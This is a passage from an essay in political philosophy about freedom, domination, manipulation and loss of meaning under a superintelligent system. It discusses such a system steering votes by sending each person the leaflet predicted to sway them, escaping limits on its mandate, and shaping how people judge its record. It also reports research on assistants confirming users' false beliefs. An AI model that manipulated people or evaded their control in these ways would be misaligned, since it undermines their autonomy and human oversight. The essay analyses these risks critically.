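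His argument relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which takes its name from the Roman republic. The Romans contrasted a free person with a slave, and they considered the slave of an indulgent master a slave like any other. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can interfere on an arbitrary basis.
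3. The interference would affect certain choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the will of whoever interferes, and nothing forces them to respect what the people affected see as their interests. A tax that citizens can challenge in court and vote to repeal is not arbitrary in this sense. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire his staff for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time, so they can speak freely only because he permits it.

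Marta has plenty of freedom in the ordinary sense, but on Pettit's theory she may have none. If the system could cut off her income or forbid her to move to the coast, and nobody in the town could stop it, it dominates her even if it would never do either.

Sparrow argues that a friendly system would still dominate people even if it interfered only when this was in their interests, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In his view, freedom has to be robust, so it can't depend on a more powerful party not changing its mind. People subject to power can be free only if they are able to contest its decisions.

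A friendly system might instead ask people what they wanted and then do it, like a civil service. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, since AI can often be a tool for reaching people's own goals. But in a free society, he says, power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must give citizens reasons they accept, and it must lose power if it fails to convince them. The ultimate check is that citizens can overthrow it. They probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, which is why they would need it to be friendly.

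The last possibility is a system that would never want to harm people or to change its own motives. Sparrow answers that it could still harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure a system limited in this way would count as an agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, because its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

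Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which says that free citizens can look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping, even if one is much richer. People living under a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them. They might also find it hard to make plans because they would worry about how it would react.

As Pettit explains the test, Marta's freedom depends on whether the system's power gives her good reason to fear it or defer to it. She doesn't worry about the system at all, but that doesn't show she is free, since a brave slave is still a slave. A timid person, likewise, may be free without feeling free. If the system is almost certain to stay kind, how much reason Marta has to fear it is debatable.

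Sparrow concludes that trying to create friendly AI is a distraction. If there is a real risk that AI research will lead to superintelligence, he thinks people should reconsider whether to do the research at all. He admits that he struggles to judge how likely superintelligence is. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he considers that prospect a threat.

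Sparrow describes a kind of dependence familiar to anyone who has lived with a domineering husband or worked for an unpredictable boss. It is so bad partly because people are moody and sometimes enjoy their power. A superintelligence might be neither moody nor cruel, which would leave only the dependence. Pettit thinks dependence is objectionable in itself, however unlikely the powerful party is to interfere. Sparrow's argument relies on that claim, which people who value freedom mainly as protection against mistreatment may not accept.

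He also needs to show that freedom outweighs what people would get in return. He says the benefits would have to be spectacular. They are spectacular in Marta's world, since the system found her father's cancer in time to cure it.

### Luck's comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck breaks Sparrow's argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Freedom is something people should want.
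2. If so, they shouldn't want to live under anything that dominates them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so if the second premise is true, they shouldn't want there to be one.
4. Therefore, people shouldn't want there to be a friendly superintelligence.

The third premise depends on the claim that a friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices without their having any control over it. Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, and the argument concludes that we should not want God to exist. Many people do want God to exist, including some who don't believe he does. If they accept the reasoning about AI, they have to find a relevant difference between the two cases or give up a premise.

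Luck assumes very little about God. He requires only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI, and could intervene in the world, even if God never has. He then looks for a difference in each of Sparrow's reasons:

- God is perfectly good, but Sparrow has already said that benevolence doesn't prevent domination.
- God might consult people before doing something like flooding the world, but they couldn't remove God from power if they disliked the decision.
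- God can't have immoral desires, yet few people conclude that God isn't an agent. A decent person can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and she is still an agent. Luck takes this to weaken Sparrow's doubt about whether a system with built-in friendliness could be one.
- People can't look God in the eye as an equal either.

Luck may overlook a difference between God and an AI. Sparrow says people would stay free if an AI's design made it unable to want to act against their interests. A God who is good by nature nearly meets this condition, so Sparrow could say that God doesn't dominate anyone but that no engineer could build an AI with such a nature. Luck could reply that a good God might still act against one person's interests for the sake of others. He could also say that on Pettit's definition, people are free only if they control any interference in their lives, and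 they don't control God.

Another difference is that people would have to build the superintelligence. If God exists, nobody has ever been independent of God, so God's existence doesn't take away any independence people once had. Someone could hope that God exists and still think it wrong for a few companies to create a new master for everybody. And some people would accept Luck's conclusion about God. Kurt Baier's complaint that a divine purpose would insult people's independence is already close to that conclusion.

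Luck's own solution is to reject the first premise. He imagines a friendly superintelligence that helps people transform themselves. They become so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one version, the system can't act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the system dominates people in it.

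Luck concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. The ideal ruler would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere when that was right. It wouldn't interfere every time someone did wrong, because interference also reduces freedom. He thinks it shouldn't stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but it should stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

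Luck supports this with an argument from Anca Gheaus, one of the philosophers behind the four goods of work. She argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some extent, because removing the power to do so would also remove the intimacy and care that children need. She thinks parents should keep this domination to a minimum. Luck grants that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are, and he uses the example only to show that domination can sometimes be permissible.

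The story about the aliens shows that people's freedom doesn't outweigh everything else, which Sparrow could accept. It doesn't show that people lose nothing when something dominates them. If the police lock up a murderer, he loses something valuable, even though they are right to do it. In Luck's story, all of humanity is like the murderer. Marta's neighbours aren't planning to exterminate anyone, so they would need a different reason to accept a ruler they couldn't remove.

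A better reason might be that advanced technology makes individuals much more dangerous. If anyone in the town could design a deadly virus with the system's help, the system has to refuse some requests, and perhaps to watch what people do without its help. The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold have written about this trade-off between safety and autonomy. Its terms vary a great deal from case to case. Marta loses hardly any autonomy if nobody will help her make a virus. She loses much more if the system also stops her from climbing a dangerous mountain, where the main person at risk is herself. (Whether a superintelligence should choose to hold back in such cases is a separate question.)

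The trade-off also doesn't settle who should decide where to draw the line. A town could vote on which requests the system must refuse, and revise the list every few years. That would restrict what people could do without putting them under a ruler, provided the system changed its behaviour after a vote, which Sparrow doubts it would.

Luck argues that if the right kind of agent caused the loss of freedom, that loss wouldn't be what made creating a friendly superintelligence bad. He isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. He also doesn't claim that creating one would be good, and says it may well be very bad. This leaves him closer to Sparrow in practice than in theory, because people deciding whether to build such a system would have to judge its character before they had lived under it.

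### Kolodny's challenge to Pettit

Sparrow and Luck both assume Pettit's account of domination. In a 2023 book, the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery and caste. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks the main evil is being another person's inferior, which he calls subordination, rather than depending on someone else's will.

Domination and subordination can each occur without the other. A person can be dominated without finding out, but subordination requires the people involved to notice the difference in power, as when one welcomes it or the other fears it. A person can also be subordinate because others have more status than she does, even if none of them could interfere with her. In Kolodny's view, a person can be subordinated only to another human being, and it makes no sense to rank a person below a collective body such as a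 state.

Pettit illustrates the disagreement with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit thinks Nora is unfree until the law changes, even if Torvald is entirely well-meaning and regrets having this power. He reads Kolodny as holding that Torvald's good will and regret would be enough to solve her problem. Someone who agrees with Pettit has a reason to take Sparrow seriously, but someone who thinks a good husband is all Nora needs will probably not worry much about a good superintelligence.

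The dispute affects Sparrow's argument in another way, though Pettit's paper isn't about AI. If Kolodny is right, a superintelligence couldn't subordinate Marta, because it isn't a human being. She could complain only about the people who owned or controlled it. But Kolodny's reason for leaving out states may not apply to a system that talks to her, makes plans and overrules her. Such a system is more like a person than a state is, and she could easily come to feel inferior to it.

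Kolodny also objects that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated. Marta's neighbours could band together and drive her out of her house. No constitution could fix this, because any group of citizens strong enough to control the government would also be strong enough to overpower one of its own members.

Pettit answers by distinguishing a power that somebody has from a power that somebody might come to have. A group of racists in a café dominate a newcomer, even if they leave him alone, when they all know that the others would join in if one of them threatened him. If Marta's neighbours have never thought of acting together, no group exists that could drive her out, so nobody dominates her. She might have reason to worry that such a group will form, but only to the extent that this is likely.

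Pettit gives a similar answer about citizens who control a government. Drivers who follow the rules of the road act together to avoid collisions, but this doesn't enable them to act together against cyclists, because they have no shared plan for doing so. Likewise, elections and courts give citizens ready-made ways to restrain a government, but not to target an individual. The argument is more convincing for elections than for referendums, in which a majority may be able to vote away a minority's rights. Pettit relies on constitutional limits to prevent that.

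His distinction shows that gradual disempowerment and domination are different problems. A single superintelligence that knew it could interfere in Marta's life as it pleased would dominate her. But if thousands of AI companies and agencies each ran a small part of society, perhaps none of them could dominate her, but she would still have no influence. Republican theory can explain part of what would be wrong with this, because Pettit thinks people can complain to the state about harms that nobody intended, such as a new technology that makes their skills redundant. However, complaining would be of little use if the state no longer depended on those people.

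Pettit also denies that people who keep a regime in power can always withdraw their support. A despot's subjects support him by paying taxes and obeying his laws, and they can't simply stop together, because they have no plan that would let each count on the others. Marta's neighbours may be in the same position with the system, even if it would hand back control whenever the town asked. To remain able to take decisions back, they would need a procedure that everyone knew about, and would probably need to have practised it.

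Pettit proposes the tough-luck test for governments. If the authorities decide to build a prison behind someone's house, she should have good reason to think that she was merely unlucky and that the decision didn't depend on anyone's hostility towards her. Pettit means the test to apply to a system that citizens control on roughly equal terms, so impartiality alone isn't enough to pass. A superintelligence might be more impartial than any council, but if citizens had no control over it, being treated impartially would itself be a matter of luck.

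### Rost's conditions for legitimate authority

People might keep more control if they gave a superintelligence only a limited job. Tony Rost, who directs an institute that studies how to govern such systems, examines this possibility in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (2026). He imagines a system with a fixed task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, and tests the arrangement against six conditions he considers necessary.

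| Condition | What it requires | What Rost finds |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Accountability | The system has to justify itself and can face sanctions | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
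| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government keeps working if the system breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost traces these failures to an assumption political theorists have never had to state, that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. Most members of parliament couldn't run a central bank, but their own economists can help them see whether it has kept inflation down. Even if the bank explains itself badly, it still has to answer to parliament, and politicians can replace its governor. Rost thinks these checks would fail together with a superintelligence, because each requires people who can judge how well the system is doing.

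He distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand a decision. They may lack the tools to see how the system reached it, a problem engineers might fix. Or they may see every step but be unable to follow the reasoning, as with a proof too long and strange for any mathematician. Only the second is a permanent obstacle to legitimacy. Raz's theory of authority offers a way around this obstacle, since people can trust an authority with a good record without understanding its reasoning. But Rost points out that a superintelligence could influence how people judged its record, and might be the only one able to tell whether they were judging it well.

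His account of how a limited role expands is especially plausible. Voters may see that the system does its first job well and give it another. In an emergency, it may exceed its mandate, succeed, and get approval afterwards. And many problems have no clear boundaries, so a system in charge of flood defences will soon be advising on where to build houses. Marta's town could have reached its present state this way, by voting for each step. Rost draws a comparison with Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC and who resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the crisis. Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to go home and could punish him if he didn't.

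One could object that Rost chose conditions a superintelligence was bound to fail. He takes them from democratic theory, which requires that citizens understand and contest power, and applies them to a ruler that is by definition beyond their understanding. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results under the same conditions, so not everything fails. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because all those institutions consist of people or use fairly simple tools. He also concedes that existing institutions don't meet all six conditions perfectly, which makes it harsh to reject a superintelligence for failing one. A supporter of such a system could say that we should compare it with real governments, many of which are incompetent or cruel. Rost's classification is still useful to that supporter, since it separates problems that engineers or constitutional lawyers might solve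 from those that nobody yet knows how to approach.

Rost suggests a better proposal would divide authority among several systems that checked one another, and would restrict them to areas where people could judge the results. The rivalry might prevent any one system from doing as it pleased. But like peasants living between two lords who keep each other in check, people would be safer without being free, unless they could also do something about the systems themselves.

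## How desires and beliefs can be steered

Any check that people keep on a superintelligent system, such as a vote on whether to renew its powers, depends on what they believe and want. Rost pointed out that such a system could influence how people judged its record. It could do this without lying to them or threatening them, and might only need to know each person well enough to predict how they would react to a particular framing of the facts.

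### Why prediction changes persuasion

Suppose a town is voting on whether a superintelligent system should take over its waterworks, and the question could be presented in either of two honest leaflets. One says that bad water made forty people ill last year and that the system would probably have prevented it. The other says that the town has run its own water for 140 years and would find it hard to take the job back. Seventy per cent would vote yes if everyone read the first leaflet, but only 30 per cent would if everyone read the second.

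Suppose a campaigner in a vote about an old waterworks has two leaflets, neither of which contains a false sentence. If everyone gets the first, 70 per cent vote yes, and if everyone gets the second, 30 per cent do. Suppose also that the people who vote yes after reading the second are exactly those who would vote no after reading the first. Perhaps the first annoys them because it blames neighbours who work at the waterworks, while the second makes them feel that such an old place deserves the best care. A system that knows which leaflet persuades each person can get everyone to vote yes by sending them that one, or get everyone to vote no by sending them the other.

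In practice, some voters would give the same answer whichever leaflet they read. If people's reactions to the two leaflets were independent, 21 per cent would always vote yes and 21 per cent would always vote no. The system could then produce any result between 21 and 79 per cent in favour, which is enough to win or lose the vote. With ten leaflets, five as effective as the first and five as effective as the second, fewer than one person in 2,000 would vote no whichever they read. This arithmetic exaggerates the system's power, since someone who rejects one leaflet on principle will probably reject the rest. Prediction gives a persuader the most power over people who haven't made up their minds, but many people are undecided on most questions.

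### Whether any way of informing people is neutral

The system can predict how Marta will vote after reading either leaflet. Printing both texts on one sheet doesn't avoid the problem, because their order would affect her vote and the system could predict that too. It can also predict how she will vote if it sends nothing. Nobody can inform people neutrally if that means having no effect on what they decide.

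Neutrality could instead depend on why the system chooses one presentation over another. A teacher who shows her class a proof knows that they will believe the theorem afterwards, but she shows it because it is sound. Similarly, the system would be neutral if it would have sent Marta the same leaflet even if it had expected her to vote the other way.

People outside the system would find this very hard to check. A cruder rule would be easier to check. Everyone would get the same text, and both sides would agree on the wording before anyone calculated its effect. The agreed text would still favour one answer somewhat, but the system could no longer sort the voters. The rule would also stop the system from fitting explanations to the person, which is among the most useful things an adviser can do. Marta's father, for example, would understand the issue better if the system wrote a version just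 for him.

### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The paper contrasts manipulation with persuasion and coercion, which are more open. Someone who persuades Marta gives her reasons or makes her an offer, and leaves the choice to her. Someone who coerces her takes away every acceptable option but one, and she knows what has happened. Someone who manipulates her interferes with how she makes up her mind, and she either doesn't notice or doesn't understand how it was done.

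By this definition the sorted leaflets are manipulation, even though either leaflet would be ordinary persuasion if the whole town received it. Marta doesn't know that the system picked hers because of how she would react. People are well known to answer the same question differently when its wording changes, and the system relied on this weakness too.

Manipulation in this sense can be good for people. If Marta wants to exercise more, the system might quietly arrange for her to meet friends on their way to the river. She goes running and is glad she did, but the system has still manipulated her. On the philosopher Robert Noggle's rival account, manipulators push people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be, so a system that only steered people towards true beliefs and sensible desires would manipulate nobody. Most fraudsters count as manipulators on both accounts,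 but nearly everything a friendly superintelligence did could count as manipulation on the first account and not on Noggle's.

### AI against expert persuaders

AI systems can already persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were chatting with an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

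The best human persuaders in most groups could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table shows by how many points each group shifted opinion compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
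| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters used more facts but didn't become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

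The AI lost its advantage when the researchers slowed it to the debaters' pace, about 55 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at the slower pace. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

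The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years competed with an AI to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about the leaflets. The AI seems to have won because it supplied more information, and the researchers didn't test how much a system could gain by predicting each person. Giving someone many reasons is closer to persuasion than to manipulation, at least if the reasons are true. But nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, so people have to rely on whoever built the AI to make sure it tells the truth.

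When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but Marta talks to the system every day, and nobody has measured the effect of repeated conversations. The AI had a somewhat smaller advantage with people who already knew more about the issue, so Marta might be easier to persuade than the participants were if she relied on the system for what she knew.

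Knowing that a message comes from a machine may not protect people much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. This is some evidence against the view that people can allow for an influence once they know about it, though readers can't learn from a label why the machine chose those words.

### Whether a steered desire can be one's own

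After reading her leaflet, Marta wants the system to run the waterworks. Frankfurt, who compared the willing and unwilling addicts, would say that whether this desire is her own depends on what she wants to want. A person's will, in his terms, is the desire that moves them to act. Marta has a "second-order volition" when she wants a particular desire to be her will. Wanting to have the desire is not enough. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. Someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act is a "wanton", as small children and animals are.

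By Frankfurt's standard, Marta's desire is her own if she has thought about it and wants to act on it. But a system that can predict what will make her want something can also predict what will make her approve of wanting it. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people from before birth to like the lives it has planned for them, so they do what they want and are glad to want it. In the introduction to the anthology *Free Will* (Watson, 1982), the philosopher Gary Watson asks whether these citizens might also have second-order volitions.

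Asking whether people also approve of their approval doesn't solve the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains, manipulation can distort a person's reflective judgements as easily as her everyday desires, so each level of approval would need another above it to confirm it.

The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. Roughly, it is her own if she paid attention to the process that produced it and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her acceptance mustn't result from anything that inhibits reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. This test correctly rules out the desires instilled in *Brave New World*, because the state inhibits reflection by conditioning people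 in their sleep and giving them a drug whenever they feel uneasy.

The leaflets are a harder test. The system sent Marta the leaflet about illness because her father had been ill, and sent her neighbour the one about the town's history. If Marta would have objected to this had she known at the time, her wish to hand over the waterworks isn't autonomous, but if she wouldn't have minded because both leaflets were true, it is. The same campaign could therefore respect her autonomy and violate her neighbour's. That may be the right result, since people differ in how much they mind such treatment.

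But the system can also predict this reaction, and it could write the explanation so that more people shrug. The explanation might make Marta think harder than she has in years, and the system would still have predicted her conclusion. Christman's condition mostly permits this kind of influence, because it is meant to rule out influence that stops people from thinking. He could reply that this is just persuasion, and that good arguments don't make anyone less autonomous. That reply is fair if Marta would also have heard the best arguments on the other side and would have rejected bad ones.

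### What happens in real conversations with AI

Some people have already disowned what they did under an AI's influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could lead someone away from the truth or from her own values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her to put economic needs first, though she cares more about the forest. Or it might write a public comment for her that misrepresents her views.

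Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, in which the assistant could seriously distort someone's beliefs about reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these cases daily. They also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions that didn't fit the person's values in 0.018 per cent. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but they could see only one conversation at a time, and someone who slowly adopts a machine's values may never mention it.

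Personal subjects carried much more risk than technical ones. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

Hardly any of this looks like a machine pursuing a plan. In the typical case of distorted belief, a user wanted confirmation that, for example, people were spying on him, and the assistant gave it. Other users asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative, sent the message, and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The users who regretted their messages quite clearly fail Christman's test. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept them, so regret is an unreliable sign of steering.

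Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm positively more often than average. Companies that train assistants to get good ratings may therefore unintentionally make such conversations more common. In a separate sample of rated conversations, the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the results may not hold for other companies' assistants.

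### How this differs from upbringing and culture

One objection is that other people already shape everyone's desires. Marta's parents chose her first language and religion, and she loves the river because her father took her there. If such influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any for a superintelligence to take away. Raz allows for this influence by calling an autonomous person only "part author" of his life.

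The objection shows that influence alone isn't the problem. But Marta's parents couldn't predict her very well. Other people also influenced her, including a teacher who disagreed with her parents about religion and her best friend's family, who disagreed with them about nearly everything else. She could argue with her parents by the time she was fifteen, and she sometimes won those arguments by the time she was thirty.

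A superintelligence could influence everyone at once and tailor its approach to each person. If the same system wrote a person's schoolbooks, reported the news and advised her friends, she would have no independent source to compare it with. Champion debaters already lose to far weaker systems, so nobody could argue with it as an equal. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) similarly argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already shape what people do and think, while users have almost no power over them.

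Some cultures have come close to having a single source of ideas. A medieval village might have had one church and nobody educated enough to argue with the priest. Such villages still produced heretics, partly because the priest couldn't tell who was about to become one. A superintelligence might be able to tell, by detecting people's doubts before they were aware of them.

Several independent systems arguing with each other would restore some of the competition. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides of a dispute had equally good AI, the companies supplying it could sway the outcome by deciding which positions their models would argue for.

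### Why contentment would prove little

Even if nobody steers them, people tend to stop wanting what they can't have. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are desires people form by adjusting to the options they have left. The fox adjusts without noticing, unlike someone who deliberately trains herself to want less. He also differs from a fox who has tasted the grapes and knows they are sour. If someone lowered the vine, the first fox would probably eat the grapes, while the second would still refuse.

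Suppose a survey finds that nearly everyone in Marta's town is content. This is good evidence that they have lost nothing important only if people who had lost something would have answered differently. To use invented numbers, suppose a resident who has lost nothing has a 95 per cent chance of being content, and one who has lost something but adapted has an 80 per cent chance. A visitor who began by thinking the two kinds of resident equally common should raise their confidence that a contented resident has lost nothing only from 50 to 54 per cent. If people didn't adapt, and only 30 per cent of those who had lost something were content, the visitor's confidence should rise to 76 per cent. A system that could steer desires might make both kinds of resident equally likely to be content, even if it were only trying to make people happy.

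Complaints would be more informative than reports of satisfaction. If many people who had grown up under the system still said they missed being needed, neither adaptation nor the system's efforts to please them would easily explain their complaints.

Adapting isn't always a mistake, though. If a cellist injures her hand and comes to love teaching, nobody should wish her miserable again. People's attachment to work may be an adaptation too. For most of history nearly everyone had to work, and people are better off if they learn to be proud of what they have to do anyway. Susskind suggests something similar when he compares work to opium. Marta may say that her life was better when she built bridges because she had to work and learned to value it.

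Someone could try Elster's test on Marta's contented neighbours by offering them a real chance to run the waterworks again. If many accepted eagerly, their contentment had probably been adaptive. If they declined, the meaning of their refusal would depend heavily on who had explained the offer to them.

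## Losing the roles and standing by which people know who they are

A cellist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has to change her idea of who she is as well as what she wants. People know who they are partly through what they do, who relies on them and how they compare with others. A superintelligent system could disrupt all three without steering anyone's desires. It could end a role central to someone's identity, as it did when Marta stopped designing bridges. It could leave her with nobody who needs her in particular, because her friends and family have found better help or company. It could also replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth, which might trouble even people who never cared about a career.

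### Ground projects

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Most desires matter to a person only on the assumption that she will go on living. Someone with toothache wants a dentist, but this gives her no reason to stay alive. Other desires, which Williams called categorical, do give a person a reason to live, such as a man's desire to finish his dictionary or see his daughter grow up. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams used "ground projects" for the undertakings that give people such reasons. A ground project needn't be selfish or impressive, and a person may hardly think about it until something threatens it.

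A superintelligence could satisfy the first kind of desire very well. It could keep Marta fed and healthy for two hundred years, but she might still have no reason to want to live that long. This is why wealth doesn't make up for the loss of a ground project. But most people have several ground projects, and Williams thought that a person might see no reason to go on only if she lost all or most of them. Marta has lost her work on bridges, but she still has her daughter to live for.

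A ground project can also end by succeeding. Suppose a doctor has spent thirty years trying to rid her region of malaria, and the system does it in a month. She has what she most wanted and would be ashamed to complain, but she has no idea what to do next. Campaigners who win sometimes have the same problem. They can usually join another campaign, but if Scripter is right that meaning is thick, the new one will take years to mean as much to them.

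### The Crow after the buffalo

The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a deeper kind of loss in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow, a Native American nation of the northern plains, lived by hunting buffalo and often fought their neighbours. By the mid-1880s the buffalo had gone, and the Crow had moved onto a reservation in what is now Montana. Their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white writer many years later but wouldn't talk about this period. He said that when the buffalo went away, "the hearts of my people fell to the ground", and added, "After this nothing happened."

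In the ordinary sense, a great deal happened. Plenty Coups farmed, went to Washington to argue for his people's land, and lived until 1932. Lear asks what he could have meant, other than that he was depressed, and answers that the Crow had lost the acts that made a life count. During a battle, a warrior could plant a coup-stick in the ground to mark a line from which he would not retreat. After the government ended fighting between the nations, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but there was no longer a line to hold or abandon, so he had lost the chance to be either brave or cowardly. Even cooking a meal had been part of preparing people to hunt and fight. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, said she was trying to live a life she didn't understand.

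Something similar has happened to Marta on a small scale. When she signed a bridge design, she was answering for the safety of everyone who would cross it. She still cares about that work and can still write her name on a drawing, but she can no longer take on that responsibility by signing, because nobody will rely on her signature.

Lear's title refers to how Plenty Coups responded. As a boy he had dreamed that the buffalo would vanish and that a storm would blow down a forest, leaving one tree, the home of a chickadee, a small bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took this to mean that the Crow would survive if they listened and learned. Lear thinks Plenty Coups was reasonable to hope that a good life would still be possible, even though nobody could yet say what it would consist of. The Crow kept some of their land. They also recovered a major ceremony, the Sun Dance, though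 this took more than one lifetime. They had given up theirs in about 1875 and learned one again from the Shoshone in 1941.

The comparison with AI has limits. The United States took most of the Crow's land, many Crow died of disease, officials suppressed their ceremonies, and schools tried to stop their children from being Crow. The Crow therefore had many reasons for despair besides the one that interests Lear, and his sources can't show how much each contributed. Marta's neighbours, by contrast, grew richer and may have voted for every step. Their whole way of life also wasn't built around one or two activities, so a similar loss should hurt most of them much less.

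In one respect, though, people in Marta's world could be worse off than the Crow, who could learn new roles from their neighbours. Plenty Coups urged young people to get an education, and a Crow child who became a lawyer could win a case that mattered. If no human effort is needed anywhere, people have no neighbours who can teach them a role that is still useful.

### Lee Sedol's retirement from Go

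Lee Sedol turned professional at 12 and won 18 world titles. He lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in March 2016 and retired in November 2019. He explained that even if he became the best player through frantic efforts, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (The Next Web, *World champion Go player retires*, 2019). He also said that losing had meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing" (The Star, *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, 2024).

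Lee could still have played professionally. The tournaments continued, AlphaGo couldn't enter them, and his older brother still plays professionally. One explanation for his retirement, supported by his 2019 statement, is that his ground project was to be the best there was, and a machine had put that out of reach.

Lee Sedol's later remarks suggest that he had also lost his sense of what he was doing when he played. The Star reports that he saw Go as an art and an extension of the player's personality. He had been proud of his creative play, but according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Hassabis and Lee Sedol Meet Again After Ten Years* (2026), his match against AlphaGo made him think he had been a frog in a well, a Korean expression for someone who mistakes a narrow view for the whole world. In Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he compares learning Go from AI to looking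 at the answer sheet.

Even his one win fits this explanation. At an event in March 2026, he said he would never have played the celebrated move that won him the fourth game if his opponent had been a person. Kim (2026) reports in *Lee Sedol: AI Plays Go at a Divine Level* that he played it only to trigger a bug in AlphaGo, and knew that it went against everything he believed about the game. It was the only time he did so. By his own standards, he had placed a stone on the board without really playing Go, much as a Crow man might push a stick into the ground.

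But most Go players still find Go meaningful, whereas the coup-stick lost its meaning for every Crow. So how much someone loses to a machine depends on what they valued in their role. A player who loves competing against another person has lost little. AI may also not have been the only reason Lee retired, since he was 36 and many top players are past their best by that age.

Lee Se-dol has since written books, designed board games, and founded an academy that teaches Go to children. He is the "I" in the title of Yeon (2026), *I Too Lost My Job to AI*, in which he says there is no need to panic. In The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*, he says that human moves carry a player's personality and emotions, and concludes, "The human game can continue." This is encouraging, but people want to hear from him because he was once a champion, and few lorry drivers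 replaced by software will be able to make a living by lecturing about it.

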